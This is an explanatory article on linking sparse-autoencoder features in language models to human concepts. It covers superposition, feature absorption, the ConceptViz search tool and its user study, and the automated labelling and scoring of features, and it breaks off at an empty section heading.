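# Linking neural network features to human concepts and validating the links

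## Features, concepts and what it takes to link them

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained neural networks, and part of that work is matching features to concepts. A *feature* is a measurable unit inside the network, and a *concept* is a category that a person can name and recognise. For example, a researcher looking for a feature that represents Portuguese text in a language model might find one that is active on Portuguese sentences. The researcher then has to work out whether it represents Portuguese or something related, such as Romance languages in general or accented letters. The claim that a feature represents a particular concept is empirical, and much of the difficulty lies in noticing when it is false.

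### Activations and polysemantic neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of numbers, its *activations*. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result back to that vector. The running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model multiplies this total by a matrix, $W_U$, with one row for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every possible next token a score, its *logit*, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a concept search tool around the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token at each layer.

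Many neurons, the individual entries of a layer's internal vector, are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This makes single neurons less natural units to study than they first appear. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

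The usual explanation is *superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if each feature has its own direction in activation space and the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small case with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, with strength $t$, projecting the activation onto its direction gives $t$, and projecting it onto either of the others gives $-t/2$. Setting negative values to zero recovers all three strengths exactly. If all three features are active with equal strength, the vectors cancel, and the activation is the same as when no feature is active. The scheme therefore works only when few features are active at once. Language seems to meet this condition. For example, most sentences have nothing to do with HTTP requests, and hardly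 any concern HTTP requests in Korean.

Superposition is probably not the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Shi and colleagues point out that if you start with two orthogonal feature directions, each aligned with a neuron, and rotate them by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the directions are still orthogonal. Bricken and colleagues describe a single on-off neuron used to predict the next token in four mutually exclusive contexts, each with its own correct token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron is on for one context and about 0.7 if it is on for two, so training favours the mixed neuron. Whatever the cause, the practical conclusion is to look for directions rather than neurons.

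### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second, simple network that researchers train on the activations of the first one in order to find such directions. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers $z$, the sparse code:

$$z = \sigma(W_{enc}x + b_{enc})$$

Here $\sigma$ sets low values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the code:

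$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_f z_f d_f$$

The number $z_f$ is the activation of feature $f$ on this token, and $d_f$ is its *decoder direction*, the vector that the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The vector $b$ is a constant offset. The reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the sum does not capture.

The dictionary of directions is larger than the vector it describes. The SAEs in ConceptViz have 16,384 features for 2,304 numbers, about seven per dimension. With that many directions to choose from, countless different codes would rebuild the same $x$, and the training loss has to pick out the sparse ones:

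$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_f |z_f|$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes activations in proportion to their size. According to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a high $\lambda$ pushes more of the code to zero and loses information, while a low $\lambda$ reconstructs well but leaves many features active on each token, which makes them harder to interpret. Newer designs control sparsity differently, for example by keeping only the few largest activations or, as JumpReLU does, by learning a separate threshold for each feature, but they face the same trade-off.

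Neither term of the loss depends on meaning, so a feature comes out of training with a number but no name. Bricken and colleagues' first detailed example is A/1/3450, feature 3450 from dictionary training run 1 on model A. After training, they scored each token for how likely it was to come from Arabic script and found that the feature responds to such text. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The share was 25% at the faintest activations and 98% above an activation of 5. This was an easy case, as they say, because Arabic characters have their own block of character codes, which a program can recognise. There is no such ready-made test for a feature that responds to text about fantasy games.

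### Why a concept may not have a feature of its own

Even the Arabic-script feature is inactive on several instances of the prefix "al-", and a different feature, A/1/3134, is active in exactly those places.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways this can happen. The milder is *feature splitting*. For example, a small SAE might have one feature for mathematics where a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the paper reports a feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". Someone who wants a "starts with L" detector can use both features together.

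*Feature absorption* is worse because it is hard to see. Another SAE for the same model has a feature, 6510, that looks like a detector for tokens starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines how often its activations are right with how many S-tokens it catches, is 0.81. Yet it does not activate on the token "short". A more specific feature, 1085, activates instead, and its decoder direction contains a small component of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues had located that direction by training a simple classifier on the model's activations. The component is about a fifth as large as in feature 6510, but feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short", so the contribution is roughly equal. When they set feature 1085 to zero on that token, the model's score for the correct first letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the S component from feature 1085, setting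 it to zero had no significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why training produces this. Every "short" token starts with S, so an SAE with one clean feature for each property must activate both on that token, for a penalty of $2\lambda$ if each has strength 1. If the "short" feature instead has the direction $d_{short} + d_S$ and the S feature does not activate, the reconstruction is identical and the penalty falls to $\lambda$. If the SAE keeps all directions at length one, the penalty is about $1.4\lambda$, still below $2\lambda$. Shi and colleagues caution that such a construction does not prove that the best possible SAE always absorbs. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, with average rates of up to about 0.35 and higher rates in wider and sparser dictionaries. Those rates cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds set by hand.

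*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states both problems in terms of sets, treating a concept as the set of inputs that fall under it and a feature as the set of inputs on which it is active. In splitting, the set of one broad feature is roughly the union of several narrower sets that barely overlap. In absorption, some inputs of the narrower concept lie outside the set of the broader concept's feature. Linking a feature to a concept means claiming that their sets nearly coincide, but SAE training does not force them to.

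### Three kinds of evidence about a feature

Take an invented feature, number 412, and suppose that somebody suspects it of representing rain.

The most common evidence for linking a feature to a concept is a list of inputs that activate the feature. Researchers run a large body of text through the model, record $z_{412}$ on every token, and look at the tokens with the highest values. For example, the feature might reach 3.1 on "drizzle", 2.6 on "downpour" and 0.4 on "sprinkler", and stay at zero on "violin". A language model usually reads such examples and writes the label. To measure how well the feature tracks the concept, researchers often use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen text with the concept gets a higher activation than a randomly chosen text without it, with ties counting half, so 1 means perfect separation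 and 0.5 is chance level.

A second kind of evidence, *vocabulary projection*, requires no text. It multiplies the decoder direction by the model's output matrix, $W_U \cdot d_f$, to measure how much the direction favours each vocabulary token as the next word. Shu and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the model's layers share a residual stream, so a vector added halfway through the model is still part of the running total at the end. For example, in a model with two dimensions and a four-word vocabulary, if $d_{412} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the row of $W_U$ for "wet" is $(1, 2)$, the projection for "wet" is $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$.

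Thirdly, one can change the activations while the model runs and watch the output, which researchers call *steering*. In its basic form it adds a multiple of the decoder direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha d_f$$

Suppose the model has just read "Tomorrow will be", its final vector is $x = (-1, 0)$, and $\alpha = 2$.

| Word | Row of $W_U$ | $W_U \cdot d_{412}$ | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
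| wet | (1, 2) | 2.2 | −1.0 | 3.4 |
| umbrella | (2, 1) | 2.0 | −2.0 | 2.0 |
| piano | (1, −1) | −0.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| dry | (−1, −1) | −1.4 | 1.0 | −1.8 |

Before the change, "dry" has a probability of about 76% and "wet" about 10%. Afterwards, "wet" has 79% and "dry" less than 1%. In this toy model, the steering result follows directly from the projection because there is nothing between the feature and the output. In a real model, later layers also process the added vector, so the steering result can differ from what the projection implies. A change in output does not by itself show that the unmodified model uses the feature that way.

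*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) explains steering by raising the value of a "cats" feature in the code, decoding, and replacing the original activations with the reconstruction. This also discards the reconstruction error $e$, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to cats. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) recommends adding only the difference between the edited and original reconstructions to the original activations. For a single feature, this difference is exactly $\alpha d_f$, and adding it leaves $e$ in place.

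Comparing a feature's input and output sides is useful because SAE training uses only the activations, not their later effects, so the training objective does not build in agreement between the two sides. The two sides agreed for the Arabic-script feature. Its projection favoured tokens that help to form Arabic characters, and when Bricken and colleagues held the feature at its maximum after a prompt that counted from 1 to 10, the continuations changed in line with their interpretation. The two sides do not always agree. Feature 412 is active on words for rain, but the words it promotes include "umbrella", and someone who saw only the output side might call it "things to take on a wet day".

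### Public resources and the three stages

Training SAEs for a whole model takes a lot of computation, and many linking projects use public ones. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and for some layers of the 27B model. Shi and colleagues count more than 400 SAEs in the set and estimate that producing it took over 20% as much computation as training GPT-3. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

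The labels mostly come from Neuronpedia, an open-source platform created by Johnny Lin. Users can search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the meaning of their labels, or run their own text through a model to see which ones activate. Each feature's page shows its top activating texts and the tokens its direction makes more likely, and the site also offers steering. Li and colleagues report that GPT-4o-mini wrote the Gemma Scope labels from the top-activating samples among 36,864 text segments of 128 tokens each. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such descriptions as hypotheses. They consider the evidence weak if it consists only of selected activating examples, and stronger if the description also predicts activations on unseen texts, particularly on *hard negatives*, which resemble the concept but lack it, such as a sentence about a garden sprinkler for feature 412.

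A *linking pipeline* is a workflow that starts with a concept or a feature and ends with a tested match. ConceptViz divides it into identification, interpretation and validation. Identification compares the SAEs for the model's different layers and picks one that matches the concept well, here "rain". Interpretation narrows that SAE's thousands of features to a few that are close to "rain" in meaning, and uses activating examples to work out what each one responds to. Validation tests the proposed link with new inputs and with steering.

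*Concept-first* work starts from a concept, such as "rain", and looks for its feature, while *feature-first* work starts from a feature, such as feature 412, and looks for a label. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) traces a shift from concept-first to feature-first work. Earlier studies tested networks for a fixed list of concepts and could miss anything not on the list, whereas newer ones have a language model write an open-ended description of a given unit. The two approaches can produce different feature-concept pairs. In Chanin and colleagues' SAE, a search that starts from the concept "starts with S" finds feature 6510 but misses feature 1085, which carries the first-letter information for "short". A search that starts from feature 1085 finds variants of the word "short", and nothing in those examples suggests a label that mentions S.

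## ConceptViz: from a typed concept to a tested feature

In ConceptViz, the user types a concept, and the system suggests a layer of the model and some features in that layer. The user then tests a feature on new text and by steering. Li and colleagues at Zhejiang University presented the system in November 2025 at IEEE VIS, a visualization conference. The search uses the labels that GPT-4o-mini wrote for Neuronpedia, so a wrong label can make it suggest the wrong features.

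### Identification: choosing a layer

Li and colleagues use one residual-stream SAE for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. With 16,384 features per SAE, that makes 425,984 labels to search. An embedding model from OpenAI, text-embedding-3-large, turns every label into a vector of 3,072 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The same model embeds the query. The system then scores each label by its cosine similarity to the query:

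$$\cos(q, l) = \frac{q \cdot l}{\|q\|\,\|l\|}$$

The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. People call this *semantic search* because a query can match a label that shares none of its words, so "rain" should score well against "wet weather". These vectors describe the labels, not Gemma's activations, so at this stage the search reflects what a feature is active on only as far as its label describes it correctly.

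To recommend an SAE, the system pools all the labels, takes the 10, 100 and 1,000 closest to the query, and counts how many come from each SAE. It ranks the SAEs by that count at each of the three cut-offs and averages the ranks:

$$\text{AvgRank}(SAE_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|} \sum_{K \in \mathcal{K}} \text{Rank}(SAE_i, \text{Top-}K), \qquad \mathcal{K} = \{10, 100, 1000\}$$

A lower value is better. Suppose that there are only three SAEs and that the query "rain" gives these (invented) counts:

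| SAE | In top 10 | In top 100 | In top 1,000 | Ranks | AvgRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 5 | 30 | 310 | 1, 2, 2 | 1.67 |
| Layer 11 | 3 | 45 | 290 | 2, 1, 3 | 2.00 |
| Layer 20 | 2 | 25 | 400 | 3, 3, 1 | 2.33 |

Layer 4's average is (1 + 2 + 2) / 3 ≈ 1.67, so the system recommends it. Layer 20 comes last even though it has by far the most labels in the top 1,000. The average gives each cut-off the same weight, so a few very close matches can outweigh a large number of loose ones. It also ignores margins, so layer 4's lead of two labels in the top 10 counts as much as layer 20's lead of 90 in the top 1,000.

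The top 10 features can come from at most 10 of the 26 SAEs, so at least 16 SAEs tie at zero, and the formula doesn't specify how to rank ties. A more serious worry is that the counts favor SAEs that split a concept into many features. If one SAE has separate features for drizzle, thunderstorms and monsoons, each adds to its count, while an SAE with a single clean rain feature gets one point for it. AvgRank therefore finds a layer with many labels about the topic, which may not be the layer with the best single feature.

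The query can also be ambiguous. Li and colleagues give the example of "interest", which could mean a bank rate, a hobby or attention. ConceptViz has GPT-4o suggest rewordings and plots how similar the 2,000 closest labels are to the query, so the user can see whether a new wording matches better. This helps with ambiguous words, but a rewording can also raise the similarity scores just by sounding more like a label. For "superhero", the ConceptViz user guide gives "superhero characters and narratives" as a possible suggestion. The feature later selected in its tutorial is labelled "references to superhero characters and their narratives".

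### Interpretation: from a layer to a feature

Once the user has picked an SAE, ConceptViz draws the SAE's features as points on a map. It uses UMAP, a method that flattens high-dimensional points into two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. The input is again the label embeddings, so two features lie close together if their labels have similar meanings, whatever their decoder directions. The query appears as a red pin, and the points that match it are blue.

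A map with 16,384 points is hard to read, so the system also groups the labels into 10, 30 or 90 clusters, depending on how far the user has zoomed in. It builds the clusters from the bottom up, each time merging the pair that adds least to the variance within clusters. Then it gives each cluster $c$ five keywords by scoring every term $t$ in its labels:

$$\text{score}(t, c) = \frac{f_{t,c}}{\sum_{t'} f_{t',c}} \times \log \frac{|C|}{|\{c' \in C : t \in c'\}|}$$

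The fraction is the term's share of all the words in the cluster's labels. The logarithm's argument is the number of clusters divided by the number that contain the term. If "references" occurs in all 30 clusters, its score is zero however often it appears, because $\log(30/30) = 0$. A term that makes up 2% of one cluster's words and occurs in 3 of the 30 clusters scores $0.02 \times \log 10 \approx 0.046$.

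Clicking on a point opens the evidence about that feature, including a vocabulary projection and a chart of the tokens on which the feature is most active. The most original part is a plot that compares the feature's activations with its label. The system takes sample texts from across the feature's range of activation and ranks them both by the feature's highest activation in the text and by the cosine similarity between the text's embedding and the label's. The plot shows activation rank on the vertical axis and similarity rank on the horizontal axis. If the label is good, the texts fall roughly on the diagonal.

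Feature 412 in the toy example has the label "rain". A text about a garden sprinkler might appear in the upper left corner, with high activation and low similarity. Texts in that corner suggest that the feature responds to something the label leaves out. Texts that fit the label but barely activate the feature, such as a report on the monsoon, appear in the lower right corner. A large number of texts there suggests that the label is too broad.

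Neither corner proves that a label is wrong. The embedding covers the whole text, while a single token can set the highest activation. An article on cricket that mentions rain once could land in the upper left even if "rain" is the right label. Text embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so a label about form, such as "words that start with S", would probably give a scattered plot however accurate it was. The plot is best used to pick texts to read, and the interface lets the user select a region and open the full sentences.

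### Validation: new text and steering

On the input side, the user types a text, and the system runs it through Gemma to show the feature's activation on each token. The user can also click a token to list other features in the same SAE that activate strongly on it. This list depends only on activations, so it can include features that the label search missed.

On the output side, the user enters a prompt and picks several steering strengths, and the system shows the continuations side by side. Negative strengths push the output away from the feature. ConceptViz does not score the continuations, so the user judges them by reading them.

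### Two published searches

Li and colleagues describe two searches by domain experts. Both ended with a description of the feature that differed from its label.

In the first, the expert typed "plant" and took a suggested rewording, "words related to plant and its associations with cultivation, agriculture". The best matches were concentrated in the early layers, and the expert chose layer 4. On the map, a cluster about the environment contained feature 983, labelled "references to plants and plant-related topics". Its vocabulary projection and top tokens fitted the label well, with forms such as "plant", "plants" and "planted". But one text in the activation-similarity plot had high activation and low similarity. The expert opened it and found "plant" used to mean a factory.

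So feature 983 responds at least partly to the word itself. The expert concluded that it mainly recognises the token "plant" while associating it with botany, and further texts containing the word gave similar results. A botanical text without the word, say about oak roots and moss, would complement these tests. If the feature stayed at zero there, "the word plant" would be a better label than "plants".

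To test steering, the expert used the prompt "I walked into the most beautiful garden in the world and wanted". With the feature turned up, the continuations were full of plants and botanical words. Without steering, they still described the garden but named fewer plants, and with the feature suppressed, they shifted towards the surroundings and the visitor's feelings. This is decent evidence that the decoder direction pushes the output towards the botanical sense, although a garden prompt makes plants likely anyway, so a prompt about something else would have been a harder test.

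The other search, for "superhero", led to feature 6610 in layer 11. The feature activated strongly on superhero names in the expert's own sentences. When the expert steered the model's response to "My favorite hero is", high strength produced names like "Dr. Strange", while lower strengths produced vaguer characters.

The expert then clicked on tokens such as "Superman" and "Batman" to see which other features were active on them. This revealed three more, in clusters whose keywords, "technical", "medical" and "scientific", seemed unrelated to heroes. One of them, 12945, was most active on texts that had nothing in common, so the expert dismissed it. Another, 9638, was close to 6610 on the map, and its top tokens related to heroic films. It was active on Harry Potter but not on Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend. The expert concluded that 9638 represents characters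 from entertainment franchises and 6610 a general idea of heroes.

Those tests support the conclusion about 9638 fairly well. The conclusion about 6610 needs more evidence, because the absence of 9638 on Hercules is evidence only about 9638. To count as a general hero feature, 6610 would have to be active on Hercules, and preferably on a firefighter too. The search also shows how much the test sentences matter. Harry Potter and Hercules could separate the two features, but Superman and Batman could not, because both are superheroes and franchise characters.

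Readers can replay this search in an online demo. The demo uses pre-computed data, so anyone who wants to try another concept has to install the system.

### The user study

Li and colleagues also had 12 undergraduate and master's students in computer science try the system. All had taken part in language model research and knew something about SAEs, and three had worked on explainability. Each session had four 20-minute parts. After an introduction, the students had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They then chose a concept of their own, such as food or history, and tried to find and validate at least one feature for it. Finally, they filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview.

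The students rated the questionnaire's ten statements from 1 to 5. Mean ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the three-stage workflow and for willingness to use the system again. The six parts of the interface had mean ratings between 4.42 and 4.58. Of the 120 ratings, four were neutral and none were negative. Students were a little more critical in the interviews. One said that steering sometimes took several attempts to show anything meaningful, and that the map did not always separate relevant and irrelevant features well.

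These ratings show that the students liked the system, but not that it works better than the alternatives, since nobody used another tool for comparison. Neuronpedia's own search over the same labels would have been a natural choice. The study also didn't measure whether users found the right feature. For the "negative emotions" task, Li and colleagues could have reported how many of the 12 participants chose the same feature, or how well each choice separated sad and angry texts from neutral ones. They acknowledge that their participants all knew about SAEs and that guided tasks may not reflect real research.

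A smaller study of a later tool has the same gap, but its participants had more complaints. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for exploring models that sort texts into classes. It ranks features by how they relate to the model's predictions and errors instead of by label. For example, a user can look for features whose activating news articles are most often science and technology stories that the model mislabels as business. Five PhD students who work on interpretability or explainability each spent half an hour exploring a news classifier with it. They found the rankings helpful, but several said the text snippets were too short to tell what a feature represents, and some doubted the quality of the SAE itself. Three wanted to search for features by the tokens that activate them.

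### What a search over labels misses

If a feature's label is wrong, a search over labels misses the feature when somebody looks for what it really represents and returns it when somebody looks for what the label describes. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives the example of feature 31936. Neuronpedia described it as representing third-person singular verbs, but it is active on the word "Hates" in film titles, and sample sentences written to fit the label did not activate it.

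How common this is depends on the SAE and on how one checks. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested labels for the same family of SAEs that ConceptViz searches. A language model wrote new texts from each label, and the test measured how reliably those texts activated the feature. The scores were 0.75 at layer 3, 0.30 at layer 7, 0.36 at layer 11, where the superhero search took place, and 0.28 at layer 23. These numbers are rough because the test covered only ten features per layer. The labels also differ from those in ConceptViz. GPT-5 wrote the ones tested here, while ConceptViz's come from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, and are probably no more reliable.

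Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *SAEVerbalizer* that Neuronpedia's labels for features in Gemma Scope 2, a newer set of SAEs, also varied substantially in reliability. They wanted to use these labels as training data, so they had a language model score each one on whether the activating examples shared a coherent pattern, how specific the label was, and how consistently the examples supported it. They kept only the labels that scored well enough. ConceptViz, by contrast, compares the query with every label regardless of quality, which causes problems when a query matches the label of a feature that has no coherent pattern.

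There is some evidence that labels can be good enough for a useful search. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used label search to retrieve documents by properties such as tone or reasoning style. Their method picks the features whose labels are closest to a query, optionally has a language model rerank them, and scores each document by a weighted sum of their activations. It generally matched or beat ordinary text embeddings. Results dropped only slightly when the method skipped reranking and relied on label similarity alone, and new labels improved results on data that resembled the texts used for labelling. However, a few bad labels do little harm in document retrieval because each score combines many features. A ConceptViz user usually wants one feature, so other features can't compensate if its label is wrong.

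Li and colleagues accept that their system depends on the quality of the SAEs and the automatic labels. They argue that users need not trust the labels, because the later stages let users confirm or challenge the search results. They add that better labels can replace the current ones as the field improves.

This works well for catching false hits. It revealed the factory sense of "plant" and the incoherence of feature 12945. It works much less well for catching misses, because users can only test features they have found. The list of features active on a chosen token helps somewhat, and it turned up feature 9638. But that list covers a single SAE, which the user has already chosen based on its labels. If the best superhero feature is in layer 15 under a bad label, nothing in the workflow leads to it.

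The more direct remedy is to search by activation. *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast* (Lin, 2025) describes two such searches on Neuronpedia. One lists the features that are most active on a typed text, and the newer one does this for each token. Lin typed in some words beginning with Z and found a feature that seemed to represent exactly that property. The feature was in a Matryoshka SAE, a design that aims to reduce problems such as absorption. Lin then tested it on 427 Z-words from a Scrabble list, and it was active on all of them. The test could not detect false alarms, because the list had no words with other initials.

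Activation search requires the user to think of suitable texts, and features that are active on almost everything crowd the results unless a filter removes them. The token-by-token version also covers only one SAE at a time. AI agents can take over some of the work. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026), agents search for a concept's feature without labels by writing test texts and reading the activations.

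### Starting from a list or from a map

Two related tools use the same kind of labels but do not start from a single typed concept. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAE Semantic Explorer, which starts from a whole list of concepts. The paper uses two lists, one of 1,448 everyday concepts in 53 categories such as mammals and food, and one of 1,683 academic subjects. For each concept, the tool retrieves the features in each layer of Gemma 2 2B whose labels have a similarity to the concept above 0.5. Users can then compare categories across layers. For example, features for food and for electronic devices are mixed together in early layers and more clearly separated in deeper ones.

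Yan and colleagues are wary of UMAP because reducing thousands of dimensions to two can separate similar features and place dissimilar ones close together. Next to the UMAP view they show a *ball mapper* graph. Ball mapper covers the features, in their original high-dimensional space, with overlapping balls, then draws each ball as a node and connects two nodes if their balls share a feature. In one case, two features about music albums were nearest neighbours in the original space but not on the UMAP map, and they appeared in the same node of the graph. The same caution applies to ConceptViz, where the distance between two points on the map helped the expert decide that feature 9638 was worth examining.

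The graph does not help with bad matches between concepts and labels. When Yan and colleagues searched for "fox", the tool consistently returned features related to Fox News. Like Li and colleagues, they call label quality a key limitation.

Concept Explorer lets users browse maps of features instead of entering a query. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), who present it in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that a query only helps people who already know what they are looking for. They had GPT-5 mini label 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, and arranged the label embeddings in a hierarchy of maps. To build a coarser map, their method takes random walks between similar labels and keeps the most visited ones as landmarks. Each landmark represents a region of the finer map below, which the user can open. Small or isolated regions point to unusual features. In a region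 full of punctuation features, for example, they found a rare one for dashes and list markers. Their only evidence is this one exploration of the map, and they ran no user study or steering experiments.

The tour also shows how a labelling error can be mistaken for a discovery. The prompt for GPT-5 mini marked each activating token with double angle brackets, and some of the labels mention the brackets as if they were in the original text. For example, the label for feature 18379 describes it as active on words like "click", "often highlighted inside" such brackets. Marcílio-Jr and Eler list placeholder markers of this kind among the concepts they found in one region of the map, but at least some of these markers probably come from the prompt.

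## Labels written from activating examples

ConceptViz and similar tools use labels from a feature-first method, where a language model summarises texts that activate a feature. Researchers often also use a language model to score the label by checking how well the label predicts the feature's activations. Both steps depend heavily on which texts the researchers pick.

### OpenAI's explain-and-predict method

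OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) developed the method, using GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 first reads passages on which a neuron is active and writes a short explanation. Then, in a step called *simulation*, a model given the explanation but not the activations predicts how strongly the neuron activates on each token of a passage. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they have no linear relation.

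OpenAI ran this on all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 of them (about 0.3%) got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Larger models wrote better explanations, but even GPT-4 did worse than humans. Explanations also improved when GPT-4 came up with possible counterexamples and revised the explanation based on the neuron's actual activations on them. Some of the low scores are probably due to polysemantic neurons, which no short description fits.

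An explanation can also score well without fitting the neuron's weaker activations, because researchers usually compute the correlation on a mix of random passages and the passages that activate the neuron most. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) treated GPT-4's explanations as claims that a neuron activates on every text that refers to some concept and on no other text. By this standard, even the most confident explanations had high error rates.

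### EleutherAI's pipeline

SAEs produce units that are easier to label, but there are many more of them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper pipeline built for SAE features. The team, mostly from EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools, released the code as a library named Delphi.

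The pipeline first runs 10 million tokens of web text through the model in chunks of 256 tokens and records every feature's activations. Some features get few or no examples this way. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% were never active and about 30% were active at most 200 times.

For each remaining feature, the pipeline picks 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and shows them to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B. Double angle brackets mark the activating tokens, and a list after each excerpt gives their strengths. The prompt begins with a few solved cases. In one of them, the brackets enclose "over the moon" in "and he was over the moon to find", and the three words have strengths of 5, 6 and 9. Other excerpts in the same case mark "till the cows come home" and similar phrases, and the sample answer is a label about common idioms. The instructions are to write one short description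 without mentioning the brackets. This rule is useful because some labels in Concept Explorer were written as if the brackets were part of the text.

Most other details of the prompt matter little. Paulo and colleagues tested prompt variations on more than 500 features and found that scores stopped rising at about 40 examples, and that asking the model to reason step by step made almost no difference. Labels by Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human all scored about the same. The choice of excerpts matters more. Researchers can use the excerpts with the strongest activations, a random sample of all activating excerpts, or equal numbers from each tenth (decile) of the activation range.

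### Scoring a label

Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts that activate the feature from texts that do not. In their *detection* score, an LLM judge reads the label and five unmarked excerpts in random order, then answers 1 or 0 for each. The test uses 100 activating excerpts, ten from each decile, and 100 random excerpts on which the feature is inactive.

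Suppose that the invented feature 412 has the label "rain". The judge accepts 80 of the 100 activating excerpts, missing some weak ones about sprinklers, and wrongly accepts 4 of the 100 others. The detection score is the share of correct answers:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{80 + 96}{200} = 0.88$$

The label's *recall*, the share of activating excerpts that are accepted, is 80/100 = 0.80. Its *precision*, the share of accepted excerpts that activate the feature, is 80/84 ≈ 0.95. For comparison, the median detection score in the 131,000-feature SAE was 0.74, and randomly assigned labels scored 0.51.

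For the *fuzzing* score, the judge sees excerpts with some tokens in brackets and decides whether those tokens fit the label. For feature 412, it should accept "drizzle" and reject "Tuesday". Running both tests helps to locate a fault. One real feature is active on words such as "is" in explanatory sentences, and its label begins "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The judge could recognise the right kind of verb when it was in brackets, but nearly every English passage contains one, so the label did not help the judge tell which passages activate the feature.

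Two further scores avoid asking a judge for a verdict. *Surprisal* scoring measures how much a label helps a language model to predict a text:

$$I(x) = \log p(x \mid \text{label}) - \log p(x \mid \text{"Various unrelated sentences"})$$

A good label should raise the probability of activating texts more than it raises the probability of other texts, and the score is the AUROC of $I(x)$ for separating the two groups. *Embedding* scoring uses the label as a search query, ranks the texts by their cosine similarity to it, and again computes the AUROC. A fifth score concerns the feature's effect on the model's output and requires steering.

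To test how well the scores agree with human judgment, Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 labels on a four-point scale, checking each label against at least five texts. The costs below are estimates for 100 texts per feature, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge for every scoring method except embedding.

| Score | Correlation with human ratings | Cost per 100,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
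| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 to $18,700 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 | – |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $50 |

Fuzzing takes less compute than simulation and agrees more closely with human judgement, but it is an easier test. A label about web links with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because a simulator has to predict which part of the link activates the feature, while a fuzzing judge only has to check whether the brackets enclose a link.

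Labelling features has become much cheaper since 2023. EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, against about $200,000 with earlier methods. Projects that label fewer features can afford stronger models. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to label 540 features of Llama 3.2 1B that are active mainly on one language, and scored the labels by detection and fuzzing. This cost about $50, or nine cents per feature, with $5 spent on writing the labels and $45 on scoring them.

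It is less clear whether labels that an expert would call good get high scores on these tests. For *Automating interpretability with agents*, interpretability researchers wrote labels using Neuronpedia, their own test prompts and steering. Their labels scored 58%, against 84% for Delphi's. The quality of the features can't explain this gap, because the features were equally bad for Delphi. The post nevertheless takes the result as weak evidence that feature quality limits the scores. The experts may have described effects on the output, which detection and fuzzing do not measure, or their labels may just have been worse.

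### What the strongest examples leave out

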